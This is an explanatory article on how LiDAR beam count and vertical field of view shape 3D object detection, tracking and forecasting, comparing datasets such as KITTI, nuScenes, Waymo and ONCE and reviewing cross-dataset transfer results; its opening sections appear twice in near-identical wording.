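# LiDAR Density and Dataset Differences in Self-Driving Detection and Motion Forecasting

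## How laser beams become detections and predicted paths

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing its reflection from a surface. An echo after 333 nanoseconds comes from a surface 50 metres away. Many self-driving vehicles carry a LiDAR on the roof, and some carry several more around the body, usually alongside cameras and radar. Software uses these measurements to find nearby cars, pedestrians and cyclists and predict where each will be a few seconds later. The vehicle needs these predictions to plan its own path.

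Researchers build and test this software on public datasets of real drives, in which annotators have drawn a 3D box around each road user. The recording vehicles carried different sensors, and their LiDARs spread 32, 64 or 128 laser beams over the height of the scene. The datasets also differ in country, car sizes and annotation rules. Software that does well on one dataset often does badly on another. The number of beams is an obvious explanation, but it is hard to test because well-known datasets with different beam counts also differ in other ways.

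### One turn of the sensor

A typical roof LiDAR is a spinning vertical stack of lasers, each fixed at a different tilt. In one full turn, called a sweep, each laser traces a ring of measurements around the vehicle. The number of lasers is the beam count, and the angle between the lowest and highest lasers is the vertical field of view.

This research often uses two datasets with quite different sensors, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, which comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a LiDAR with 32 beams between 30 degrees below the horizontal and 10 degrees above it. The sensor turns 20 times a second and reaches about 70 metres. Waymo's roof LiDAR covers only 20 degrees, from 17.6 below the horizontal to 2.4 above, according to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019). *VADet*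 (2024) notes that this LiDAR has 64 beams within those 20 degrees and turns ten times a second. Four short-range LiDARs on the sides of the car cover the first 20 metres around it.

Each measurement consists of a distance r and two angles that the sensor already knows: the azimuth φ (the direction around the vehicle) and the inclination θ (the tilt up or down). Simple trigonometry turns them into a position in space:

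x = r cos θ cos φ,  y = r cos θ sin φ,  z = r sin θ

The full set of positions is called the point cloud. Most sensors also record an intensity value for each point, which depends partly on how reflective the surface is. The same data can be arranged in a grid with one row per laser and one column per firing direction, and the grid's size is a useful summary of the sensor. *CrossLiDAR* (Nguyen, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 32 rows by 1,080 columns for nuScenes and lists 64 by 2,650 for Waymo's roof unit. Each column therefore covers about 0.33 degrees in nuScenes and 0.14 degrees in Waymo.

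Published point totals per scan are not fully reliable, as they differ between papers. Sun and colleagues report 34,000 points per frame for nuScenes and 177,000 for Waymo. The Waymo count includes all five LiDARs and the second echo of pulses that hit two surfaces. Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, list 25,000 and 160,000 for the same datasets. For detection, the number of points that land on an object matters more than the total.

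### How many lines land on a car

Take an object of height h at distance d. From the sensor's position it fills a vertical angle of about h/d radians, a good approximation as long as the object is small compared with its distance. If neighbouring beams are an angle Δθ apart, also in radians, the number of laser lines on the object is roughly

n ≈ h / (d × Δθ)

A car 1.5 metres high at 50 metres spans 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees, vertically. If the beams were evenly spaced, the 32 beams in nuScenes would cover 40 degrees with 31 gaps of 1.29 degrees, putting about 1.3 lines on the car. Waymo's 64 beams would cover 20 degrees with 63 gaps of 0.32 degrees, putting about 5.4 lines on it. These figures are averages over the car's possible positions relative to the beams, so 1.3 lines means that one line always hits the car and a second does about a third of the time.

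Waymo's LiDAR has twice as many beams as nuScenes's in half the vertical angle, so it puts four times as many lines on the same car. *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this difference by multiplying a sensor's beam count by the ratio of the two vertical fields of view. Under this correction, the 32 beams of nuScenes are equivalent to 16 of Waymo's.

With n set to 1, the formula gives the distance beyond which a car can fit between two lines without either hitting it. That distance is about 67 metres for nuScenes, near the end of the sensor's range, and about 270 metres for Waymo, far beyond the 75 metres at which the company cuts off the published data.

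The same reasoning works sideways. An object of width w receives about w / (d × Δφ) points on each line, where Δφ is the angle between columns, the sensor's horizontal resolution. Multiplying the two gives the total:

N ≈ (w × h) / (d² × Δθ × Δφ)

The number of returns from an object falls with the square of its distance. At twice the distance, a car gets half as many lines over its height and half as many points across its width on each line, so it gets a quarter as many returns. For the rear of a car 2 metres wide at 50 metres, the formula gives about 9 points with the nuScenes grid and about 91 with Waymo's, or about ten times as many, although Waymo's sensor has only twice as many beams.

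Counts from the actual datasets show a smaller difference. *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) reports an average of 108 points inside each annotated car box in nuScenes and 530 inside each vehicle box in Waymo, a factor of five. These averages include all distances, and a few nearby cars raise them considerably because of the square law. They also depend on how much of each car is hidden by other traffic and on which cars the annotators labeled.

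A sensor with more beams doesn't always put more points on each car. Cars in ONCE, a Chinese dataset recorded with a 40-beam sensor, average 424 points each, while those in KITTI, an older German dataset recorded with 64 beams, average 253. Soum-Fontez and colleagues attribute this to the tight streets of dense Chinese cities, where other cars are closer to the sensor. That is plausible, but if the beams were evenly spaced, ONCE's cars would have to be less than half as far away as KITTI's to explain the difference, so I expect the beam layout also contributes.

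## How laser beams become detections and predicted paths

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to reach a surface and reflect back to the sensor. A reflection that arrives after 333 nanoseconds, for instance, comes from a surface 50 metres away. Many self-driving vehicles carry a LiDAR on the roof, and some carry several more around the body, usually alongside cameras and radar. Software uses these measurements to find nearby cars, pedestrians and cyclists and to predict where each will be a few seconds later. The vehicle needs those predictions to plan its own path.

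Researchers build and test this software on public datasets, which are recordings of real drives in which annotators have drawn a 3D box around each road user. The recording vehicles carried different LiDARs, which spread 32, 64 or 128 laser beams over the height of the scene. The drives also took place in different countries, among cars of different sizes, and the annotators followed different rules. Software that does well on one dataset often does badly on another. The number of beams is an obvious possible explanation, but it is hard to test because well-known datasets with different beam counts also differ in other ways.

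### One turn of the sensor

A typical roof LiDAR is a spinning vertical stack of lasers, each fixed at a different tilt. In one full turn, called a sweep, each laser measures a ring of points around the vehicle. The number of lasers is the beam count, and the angle between the lowest and highest lasers is the vertical field of view.

This research often uses two datasets, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, whose LiDAR sensors differ considerably. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a LiDAR with 32 beams between 30 degrees below the horizontal and 10 degrees above it. The sensor turns 20 times a second and reaches about 70 metres. The roof LiDAR used by Waymo, a robotaxi company, covers only 20 degrees, from 17.6 below the horizontal to 2.4 above (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*). It fits 64 beams into that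 range and turns ten times a second, according to *VADet* (2024). Four short-range LiDARs around the car cover the first 20 metres.

Each measurement consists of a distance r and two angles that come from the sensor's own position: the azimuth φ (the direction around the vehicle) and the inclination θ (the tilt up or down). Trigonometry turns them into a position in space:

x = r cos θ cos φ,  y = r cos θ sin φ,  z = r sin θ

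The full set of positions is called the point cloud. Most sensors also record an intensity value for each point, which depends partly on how reflective the surface is. The same data can be arranged in a grid with one row per laser and one column per firing direction. The size of this grid is a useful summary of a sensor. *CrossLiDAR* (Nguyen, Walker and colleagues, 2026) lists 32 rows by 1,080 columns for nuScenes and 64 by 2,650 for Waymo's roof unit. Each column therefore covers about 0.33 degrees in nuScenes and 0.14 degrees in Waymo.

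Papers report different point totals per scan for the same dataset. Sun and colleagues put nuScenes at 34,000 points per frame and Waymo at 177,000, a figure that includes second echoes from pulses that hit two surfaces. *GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025) lists 25,000 and 160,000. The number of points that land on an object matters more for detecting it than the total per scan.

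### How many lines land on a car

Take an object of height h at distance d. From the sensor's position it fills a vertical angle of about h/d radians, a good approximation as long as the object is small compared with its distance. If neighbouring beams are an angle Δθ apart, also in radians, the number of laser lines on the object is roughly

n ≈ h / (d × Δθ)

A car 1.5 metres high spans about 1.72 degrees vertically at a distance of 50 metres. If the beams are evenly spaced, the 32 beams in nuScenes cover 40 degrees with 31 gaps of 1.29 degrees, so about 1.3 beams hit the car on average. The 64 beams in Waymo cover 20 degrees with 63 gaps of 0.32 degrees, so about 5.4 hit it. An average of 1.3 means that one beam always hits the car and a second hits it about a third of the time, depending on where the car sits relative to the beams.

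Waymo's LiDAR has twice as many beams as nuScenes's and packs them into half the vertical angle, so it puts four times as many lines on the same car. *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) corrects for the difference in angle by multiplying a sensor's beam count by the ratio of the two vertical fields of view, which makes the 32 beams of nuScenes equivalent to 16 of Waymo's.

With n set to 1, the formula gives the distance beyond which a car can fit between two lines without either hitting it. This distance is about 67 metres for nuScenes, near the end of the sensor's range, and about 270 metres for Waymo, far beyond the 75 metres at which Waymo cuts off its published data.

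The same reasoning works sideways. An object of width w receives about w / (d × Δφ) points on each line, where Δφ is the angle between columns, the sensor's horizontal resolution. Multiplying the two gives the total:

N ≈ (w × h) / (d² × Δθ × Δφ)

The number of points on a car falls with the square of its distance. At twice the distance, half as many scan lines cross the car's height and each line has half as many points across its width, so the car gets a quarter of the points. For the rear of a car 2 metres wide at 50 metres, the formula gives about 9 points with the nuScenes grid and about 91 with Waymo's, roughly ten times as many, although Waymo's sensor has only twice as many beams.

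Counts from the actual datasets show a smaller difference. *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) reports an average of 108 points inside each labelled car box in nuScenes and 530 inside each labelled vehicle box in Waymo, about five times as many. These averages include cars at all distances, and a few nearby cars raise them considerably because point counts fall with the square of distance. They also depend on how much of each car other traffic hides and on which cars the annotators labelled.

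The average number of points per car can differ greatly from what a sensor's beam count suggests. Cars in ONCE, a Chinese dataset recorded with a 40-beam sensor, average 424 points each, while those in KITTI, an older German dataset recorded with 64 beams, average 253. Soum-Fontez and colleagues attribute this to the tight roads of dense Chinese cities, where other cars are closer to the sensor. That is plausible, but if the beams were evenly spaced, the cars would have to be less than half as far away, so the beam layout probably explains part of the difference. Even spacing is also a simplification for Waymo, whose roof LiDAR has irregular gaps between its beams, as *Multi-Space Alignments Towards Universal LiDAR Segmentation* (2024) notes.

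### The main datasets

The *Argoverse 2* dataset (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) comes from six US cities, and its vehicles carry two 32-beam LiDARs that spin half a turn out of phase. The *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) comes from two years of driving around Europe, in vehicles with one 128-beam LiDAR and smaller 16-beam units at the sides.

| Dataset | Recorded in | Beams, main LiDAR | Vertical field of view | Points per beam | Lines on a 1.5 m car at 50 m |
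|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | 64 | −23.6° to +3.2° | 1,863 | 4.0 |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 32 | −30° to +10° | 1,084 | 1.3 |
| Waymo | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 64 | −17.6° to +2.4° | 2,258 | 5.4 |
| ONCE | several cities in China | 40 | −25° to +15° | 1,593 | 1.7 |
| Argoverse 2 | six US cities | 2 × 32 | – | about 1,500 | – |
| Zenseact | 15 European countries | 128 | −25° to +15° | 3,270 (nominal) | 5.5 |

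The last column applies the formula above, again assuming even spacing. Soum-Fontez and colleagues measured the average points per beam for the first four datasets. The Argoverse 2 figure is the 96,900 points per frame given in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), divided by 64 beams. The details of ONCE come from *One Million Scenes for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Niu and colleagues, 2021). Zenseact's field of view is the value that the *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (2023) gives for Velodyne's 128-beam model. Its 3,270 points per beam come from *An Investigation of Beam Density on LiDAR Object Detection Performance* (Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger, 2025). That number corresponds to a full turn at 0.11 degrees per step with an echo at every step, so real scans return fewer points.

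Zenseact has twice as many beams as Waymo but spreads them over twice the angle, so by this estimate almost the same number of lines land on the car. Classifying datasets as "dense" or "sparse" by beam count alone is therefore misleading for pairs like this one.

Newer recordings go well beyond all six. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* introduces KITScenes, which has seven LiDARs, 906,400 points per frame and an average maximum range of 409 metres, compared with 217 metres for Argoverse 2. Research on transfer between datasets has been slower to adopt newer recordings. Malić and colleagues still ran their 2025 tests on KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo and ONCE.

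### From points to boxes

A detector is a neural network that turns a point cloud into boxes. Each box has a centre, a length, width and height, a heading, a class such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score. Point clouds are awkward input because the points have no fixed order and most of the space around them is empty, and detectors differ mainly in how they handle these two problems.

Voxel detectors cut space into small cells, condense the points in each occupied cell into a short list of numbers, and run three-dimensional filters over the grid. SECOND, from 2018, is the standard example. PointPillars uses cells that run the full height of the scene, known as pillars. This produces a flat map from above, which a network can process as quickly as an image, but it loses vertical detail. Point-based detectors such as PointRCNN and IA-SSD skip the grid and compute features from individual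 points and their neighbours.

PV-RCNN combines these ideas by proposing boxes from voxels and then using the points to refine them. CenterPoint also usually works on voxels, but it predicts a heat map of likely object centres and a box at each peak, whereas SECOND and PointPillars adjust template boxes of typical size.

Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger argue that voxels blur the exact shape of a surface, which makes it harder to place the box precisely, while point-based methods preserve that shape. Data from different sensors also fills the grid differently. Malić and colleagues use voxels 10 centimetres wide and 15 centimetres high. At 50 metres, neighbouring lines are 1.1 metres apart in nuScenes, or seven to eight voxel layers, and 28 centimetres apart in Waymo, or about two layers. A filter that learned what a car looks like from Waymo's closely spaced lines therefore receives a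 quite different pattern in nuScenes.

Merging several sweeps can provide more points from a sparse sensor. The software uses the vehicle's own motion to shift earlier sweeps into the coordinates of the latest one, and labels each point with its age. Caesar and colleagues tested this with PointPillars on nuScenes. With 1, 5 and 10 sweeps, mean average precision (a score out of 100, defined below) was 21.9, 27.7 and 28.8, and the average error in the speed of objects was 1.21, 0.34 and 0.30 metres per second.

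The gains from merging sweeps shrink quickly, perhaps partly because each new sweep from a stationary vehicle puts its lines almost exactly where the old ones were. Merging also smears moving objects, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second leaves a 4.5-metre trail over ten sweeps. The network can use the age of the points to estimate the car's speed from that trail, which it cannot do from a single sweep. *CrossRay3D* (2025) describes adding the previous nine frames as common practice, so a "32-beam" result on nuScenes often relies on ten sweeps.

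### From boxes to tracks and paths

A detector outputs boxes for one moment at a time, and a tracker links them into tracks, which are histories of individual objects. At each new frame, a typical tracker moves every existing track forward at its estimated speed, matches the expected positions to the new boxes, and updates the matched tracks. An unmatched box starts a new track, and a track that goes unmatched for too long ends. If the detector misses a car for a second, the car's track has a gap or breaks in two. If the tracker matches boxes to the wrong tracks, two cars swap identities.

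Better detection usually means better tracking, though the relation is loose. Caesar and colleagues ran the same simple tracker on boxes from three detectors. Megvii, a LiDAR method with a mean average precision of 52.8, scored 17.9 percent on their main tracking metric, which penalises missed objects, false alarms and swapped identities. PointPillars, with a precision of 30.5, scored only 3.5 percent. The camera-based MonoDIS had nearly the same precision (30.4) but scored slightly higher, at 4.5 percent. Its tracks broke most often of the three, but the gaps were the shortest.

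The forecaster takes the tracks, usually with a map of lanes and crossings, and predicts where each road user will go. It normally outputs several possible paths with a probability for each, since a car approaching a junction might turn or carry on. In the forecasting part of Argoverse 2, each scenario lasts 11 seconds and contains position, speed and heading ten times a second. The forecaster receives the first 5 seconds and predicts the other 6. The correct answers don't need to be labelled by hand because the recording already includes those 6 seconds.

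This kind of forecaster does not receive laser points, so beam count can affect it only through the tracks. Forecasting datasets mostly supply curated tracks, which lack many of the errors found in perceived tracks (those from a running detector and tracker).

### Scoring detections

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The rule is usually a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume shared by the predicted box and the annotator's box divided by the total volume they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for a perfect match. KITTI's rules, which many cross-dataset studies adopt, require an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

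The IoU threshold for cars is stricter than it sounds. If a predicted box is exactly the right size for a car 2 metres wide but sits half a metre too far to one side, the IoU is 0.6 and the detection counts as wrong. A box with the average dimensions of a KITTI car (3.9 by 1.6 by 1.5 metres), centred exactly on the average Waymo vehicle (4.6 by 2.1 by 1.7 metres), has an IoU of 0.57. It also counts as wrong, although the detector has clearly found the vehicle.

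Both boxes would pass at a threshold of 0.4. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger therefore report results at 0.7 and 0.4. Failures that disappear at the lower threshold are localisation errors. Most of those that remain are detection errors, where the detector missed an object or put it in the wrong class. They consider detection errors more serious in practice.

Average precision (AP) sums up performance over all confidence scores. At any given cut-off, precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. With ten cars in the scene and eight reported boxes, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall 0.6. A lower cut-off lets more boxes through, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. AP is the area under the resulting curve. In the form that Sun and colleagues use for Waymo,

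AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr

where p(r′) is the precision at recall r′. The maximum smooths out dips in the curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over object classes.

nuScenes does it differently. A predicted box counts as correct if its centre lies close enough to the true centre on the ground, and mAP averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres as well as over classes. Caesar and colleagues chose this partly because small objects are so unforgiving under IoU: shift a box by the width of a pedestrian and the overlap is zero. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) adds that the rule separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent, for which sparse LiDAR often gives too little information. An AP under nuScenes rules and an AP under KITTI rules are different quantities, and a comparison between them means nothing.

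The nuScenes protocol also excludes objects with no LiDAR or radar returns. This is reasonable for ranking detectors that use the same sensor, but it is a problem for comparing sensors, because a sparser LiDAR reduces the number of objects included in the evaluation.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five average errors over the correctly matched boxes: position (metres), size, heading (radians), velocity (metres per second), and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing.

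NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The PointPillars baseline had an mAP of 0.305 on the test set and errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37. Half the score's weight is on mAP, which contributes 0.153, and the five errors contribute 0.300, for a total of 0.453.

Because NDS combines mAP with other measures, including velocity error, a rise in NDS can overstate how much better a detector has become at finding objects. In the experiment with merged sweeps, NDS rose from 31.8 percent with one sweep to 44.8 percent with ten. By the formula, 7 of those 13 points came from better velocity estimates and only about 3.5 from mAP.

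### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting scores are distances. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and the true position over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. For a path with T steps, predicted positions p̂ and true positions p,

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖,  FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

When a forecasting model predicts several paths for a road user, often six, benchmarks usually score only the best one. The miss rate is the share of road users for whom no predicted path ends within a set distance, commonly 2 metres, of where they actually ended up.

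Small errors in a car's estimated speed grow quickly on these measures. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a car will keep its current speed in a straight line for 6 seconds. If the speed is off by 0.30 metres per second, the average error of PointPillars with ten sweeps, the predicted path ends 1.8 metres from the true position. ADE is 0.9 metres, and the prediction narrowly avoids counting as a miss. With the single-sweep error of 1.21 metres per second, FDE rises to 7.3 metres and ADE to 3.7 metres. The actual effect should be smaller because real trackers smooth speed over many frames and real forecasters use the map.

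### The domain gap

Studies of transfer train a detector on one dataset, the source, and test it on another, the target. In untreated transfer nobody adapts the model in between. The raw AP is hard to interpret, because some targets are harder than others even for a detector that trained on them. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger, following earlier work, therefore express the loss as a share of what the same detector achieves with training on the target:

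domain gap = (AP trained on target − AP trained on source) / AP trained on target

Soum-Fontez and colleagues reported that CenterPoint scored 60.2 on ONCE after training on ONCE and 28.8 after training on Waymo, which is 52 percent lower.

Detectors with similar gaps can perform very differently. On the same pair of datasets, PointRCNN scored 36.3 and 16.0, a gap of 56 percent, close to CenterPoint's 52 percent. But CenterPoint's transferred model scores 80 percent higher than PointRCNN's. The gap also doesn't separate the causes of the drop. Between Waymo and ONCE, the beam count falls from 64 to 40, but the vertical field of view, the streets, the size of the cars and the annotators' definition of a vehicle also change, and the gap reflects the combined effect of all these differences.

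## Detectors tested on a dataset they were not trained on

Researchers most often test how well a detector works on a new dataset by running it there without any adaptation. This requires no special recordings, only a common data format. It also resembles what happens when a developer deploys a finished detector in a new city on a car with a different sensor.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for this kind of test in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*. They used KITTI and converted four larger datasets to its format: nuScenes, Waymo, the first version of Argoverse, and a dataset that Lyft recorded in Palo Alto. Each of these four supplied between 11,000 and 13,200 training frames, and KITTI supplied 3,712. They kept only objects within 70 metres and in view of the front camera. They trained two detectors on each dataset, PointRCNN and PIXOR (which works on a voxel grid seen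 from above), and tested every model on all five datasets.

### The effect of car size

PointRCNN scored an AP of 67.9 on Waymo's cars when trained on Waymo, but 12.3 when trained on KITTI. On KITTI's cars, it scored 68.9 when trained on KITTI and 13.2 when trained on Waymo. All four scores use the usual IoU threshold of 0.7 and the middle of three difficulty levels, which leaves out heavily hidden cars. The domain gaps, or relative drops in AP, are 82 and 81 percent, although the main LiDAR has 64 beams in both datasets.

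Wang and colleagues traced much of this loss to the size of the cars. They measured the average KITTI car as 0.9 metres shorter than Waymo's, half a metre narrower and a quarter of a metre lower. Cars in the other three datasets are much closer in size to Waymo's than to KITTI's. A LiDAR measures only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to estimate the rest of the box from the cars it was trained on. The detector trained on Waymo predicted boxes of roughly Waymo's sizes around KITTI's smaller cars.

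To check whether the detectors had missed the cars or just boxed them badly, the researchers lowered the IoU threshold on KITTI. Scores rose quickly and levelled off below about 0.4, where the models trained on the other four datasets did about as well as KITTI's own, which showed that they had found the cars. The researchers then took every detection that overlapped a real car by more than 0.2 and gave it the size of the annotated box, keeping its position and heading. The score for training on KITTI and testing on Waymo rose from 12.3 to 63.0, and the score for training on Waymo and testing on KITTI rose from 13.2 to 60.6.

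A detector on the road has no access to the true sizes, but average sizes are easy to get, for instance from sales data. Adding the average difference to every predicted box lowered the score from 13.2 to 3.7 for a detector trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI. The predicted sizes had already shifted partway towards KITTI's smaller cars, so the full correction made the boxes too small. Rescaling the cars in the training data, both points and boxes, and then training the detector a little longer raised the score to 47.1. In the other direction, from KITTI to Waymo, it raised the score to 49.4.

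The same rescaling made little difference between Waymo and nuScenes, whose cars differ less in size. The score rose from 30.8 to 32.2 for training on nuScenes and testing on Waymo, and fell from 13.7 to 11.5 for the reverse. Average car size therefore explains much of the loss between KITTI and the American data, but little of the loss between Waymo and nuScenes, the two datasets researchers most often use to study beam count.

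The experiment with true box sizes also shows roughly how much of the gap remains without size errors. True sizes also help detectors tested on their own dataset, which reach 72.6 on KITTI and 74.4 on Waymo. Relative to these scores, the gap is 15 percent from KITTI to Waymo and 17 percent from Waymo to KITTI. Detectors trained on nuScenes have gaps of 35 percent on KITTI and 32 percent on Waymo, and nuScenes is the worst training source for each of the other four datasets. Its sparse sensor could be the reason, although detectors trained on Lyft and Argoverse, which both have more beams, still have gaps of 32 and 30 percent on KITTI.

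PointRCNN's results may understate the effect of density because it resamples every scene to the same number of points. PIXOR doesn't, and in many cases it lost more accuracy. Trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, PIXOR had an AP of only 10.0 in bird's-eye view, which compares footprints on the ground and ignores height, while PointRCNN scored 45.8. The number of points matters a great deal to PIXOR, but equalising it can hurt as well as help. When Wang and colleagues resampled PIXOR's input in the same way, its score rose to 23.8. When it was trained on nuScenes instead, resampling lowered its KITTI score from 30.3 to 12.6.

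The gap also grew with distance. When PointRCNN was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, its gap in bird's-eye-view accuracy was 36 percent for cars within 30 metres, 55 percent between 30 and 50 metres, and 81 percent beyond 50 metres. Sparser returns at long range would produce this pattern, but KITTI has very few labelled cars beyond 50 metres, so the last figure is uncertain.

### Transfer scores in each direction

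The table below collects scores from papers published in 2025 for detectors tested without adaptation to the target dataset. The CenterPoint column shows averages over classes. Malić and colleagues list these scores for comparison with their own method, but Soum-Fontez and colleagues had already published them in 2023. The domain gap is the difference between these scores and those CenterPoint reached after training on the target dataset itself, which were 47.4 on KITTI, 60.2 on ONCE, 40.2 on Waymo and 18.4 on nuScenes.

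The last three columns give AP for single classes, at an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for the others. These results come from Malić and colleagues, who used the Voxel R-CNN detector. Ranges for cars also include results for two detectors from *Improving Generalization Ability for 3D Object Detection by Learning Sparsity-invariant Features* (Lu, Lin and Hsu, 2025).

| Trained on → tested on | Beams | CenterPoint, all classes | Domain gap | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
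|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → nuScenes | 64 → 32 | 7.2 | 61% | 17.2–21.5 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 32 → 64 | 0.9 | 98% | – | – | – |
| Waymo → ONCE | 64 → 40 | 28.8 | 52% | – | – | – |
| ONCE → Waymo | 40 → 64 | 13.0 | 68% | – | – | – |
| ONCE → nuScenes | 40 → 32 | 5.8 | 68% | – | – | – |
| nuScenes → ONCE | 32 → 40 | 10.7 | 82% | – | – | – |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 64 → 32 | 1.6 | 91% | – | – | – |
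| nuScenes → KITTI | 32 → 64 | 12.6 | 73% | 28.8 | 18.7 | 15.8 |
| KITTI → ONCE | 64 → 40 | 9.9 | 84% | – | – | – |
| ONCE → KITTI | 40 → 64 | 43.0 | 9% | – | – | – |
| Waymo → KITTI | 64 → 64 | 34.2 | 28% | 19.3–27.5 | 64.0 | 57.1 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 64 → 64 | 3.0 | 93% | – | – | – |

In the first three pairs, detectors lose less performance going from more beams to fewer than going the other way. The opposite is true in the two pairs that match KITTI with a sparser sensor. For example, a detector trained on KITTI loses 84 percent when tested on ONCE, while one trained on ONCE loses 9 percent when tested on KITTI. The second-largest difference between directions is between Waymo and KITTI, whose sensors have the same number of beams.

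Sorting the rows by source dataset gives a clearer pattern. The average gap is 47 percent for models trained on Waymo, 48 percent for ONCE, 84 percent for nuScenes and 89 percent for KITTI. ONCE, with 40 beams, is about as good a source as Waymo, and KITTI, with 64 beams, is the worst of the four. Soum-Fontez and colleagues found that the best source for each target and class was nearly always Waymo or ONCE, and never KITTI.

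Waymo and ONCE also have the most laser points per labelled car, so point density may partly explain this ranking, even if beam count does not. But KITTI has other disadvantages as training data: it covers one mid-sized German city and the nearby countryside, in daylight and clear weather, and its cars are unusually small. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

KITTI also seems unusual in segmentation, the task of giving every laser point a class. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), a training method that adds accumulated points improved transfer between Waymo and nuScenes in both directions but slightly worsened transfer to and from KITTI.

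Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger compared directions of transfer among three other datasets, Zenseact and two private ones from Germany called Truck and Rooftop. Truck and Zenseact have 128-beam main sensors, and Rooftop has a 32-beam one. For vehicles at an IoU of 0.7, their best detector had an average gap of 24 percent when trained on dense data and tested on other dense data, 36 percent from dense to sparse, and 67 percent from sparse to dense. At an IoU of 0.4, where mostly detection errors remain, the gaps were 14, 11 and 23 percent. As in the Waymo and nuScenes results, training on sparse data seems to hurt more than testing on it.

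At the lower threshold, one transfer between dense sensors caused a larger loss than one from sparse to dense, which the averages don't show. The model trained on Zenseact lost 21 percent on Truck, although both datasets have 128 beams, while the model trained on Rooftop lost 13 percent on Zenseact. Truck was the harder target for both models, and the Rooftop model lost 33 percent on it. Truck's main LiDAR sits 3.41 metres above the road, compared with about 2 metres in the other two datasets.

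Even detectors trained on nuScenes score low on it, so a moderate drop from training on another dataset leaves a very low score. Lu, Lin and Hsu report that a version of SECOND tested on nuScenes scored 34.9 for cars after training on nuScenes and 17.2 after training on Waymo, which is 51 percent lower.

### Cars, pedestrians and cyclists

When Voxel R-CNN was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, cars, pedestrians and cyclists scored almost the same in bird's-eye view, between 63 and 67. When height also counted, pedestrians scored 64.0 and cyclists 57.1, but cars, which are larger and normally easier to detect, scored only 19.3. Pedestrians are about the same height in both datasets (1.75 metres in Waymo and 1.76 in KITTI), but cars are not. All three classes went through the same change of sensor, so these results are good evidence that the difference in car size explains the low score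 for cars.

Pedestrian detection may not get worse on this pair of datasets. Malić and colleagues also trained SECOND on KITTI, and it scored 49.8 for KITTI's pedestrians, below the 64.0 of the detector not trained on KITTI. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ and the scores average over different difficulty levels. *FIND* (2026) reports severe drops in performance for all three classes on the same pair, as well as from nuScenes to KITTI and from Waymo to nuScenes. Results for pedestrians apparently depend a lot on the detector and how it was trained.

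Training on nuScenes instead of Waymo hurts the smaller classes most. On KITTI, the pedestrian score drops from 64.0 to 18.7 and the cyclist score from 57.1 to 15.8, while Voxel R-CNN's car score rises from 19.3 to 28.8. Sparse training data could well have this effect. By the formula for returns per object, a pedestrian 30 metres away gets about 100 points in Waymo but only about 10 in nuScenes, which leaves little shape to learn from.

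But the nuScenes model also had fewer pedestrians to learn from. *MUSDA* (Lu, Khatounabadi and Radha, 2026) reports 6.6 labelled pedestrians per frame in nuScenes and 12.8 in Waymo.

Their measurements also suggest a reason for the near-zero cyclist score when a detector is trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes. The average cyclist box is 1.77 metres high in Waymo and 1.38 metres in nuScenes, so many of the nuScenes boxes probably contain a bicycle without a rider. A detector trained to find people riding bicycles would not be expected to report those. Part of the low score may therefore come from the two datasets labelling cyclists differently, rather than from the sparser data in nuScenes.

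### What changes along with the beam count

Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger sorted the differences between driving datasets into three levels: what the vehicles drove past, how the sensors recorded it, and how annotators labelled it. They first removed the easy differences by matching the coordinate systems, detection range and class lists of their three datasets. They could not isolate most of the remaining differences, and concluded that comparing datasets cannot show how much each difference contributes.

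The first level covers the place, the type of area, the weather, object sizes, and the selection of frames for labelling. Zenseact, for example, has far more city scenes than the two German datasets, and some fog and snow. A detector trained on it misclassified a truck on a motorway as a cyclist, presumably because cyclists are common in cities. Rooftop has so few pedestrians and cyclists that the researchers mostly limited their comparisons to vehicles.

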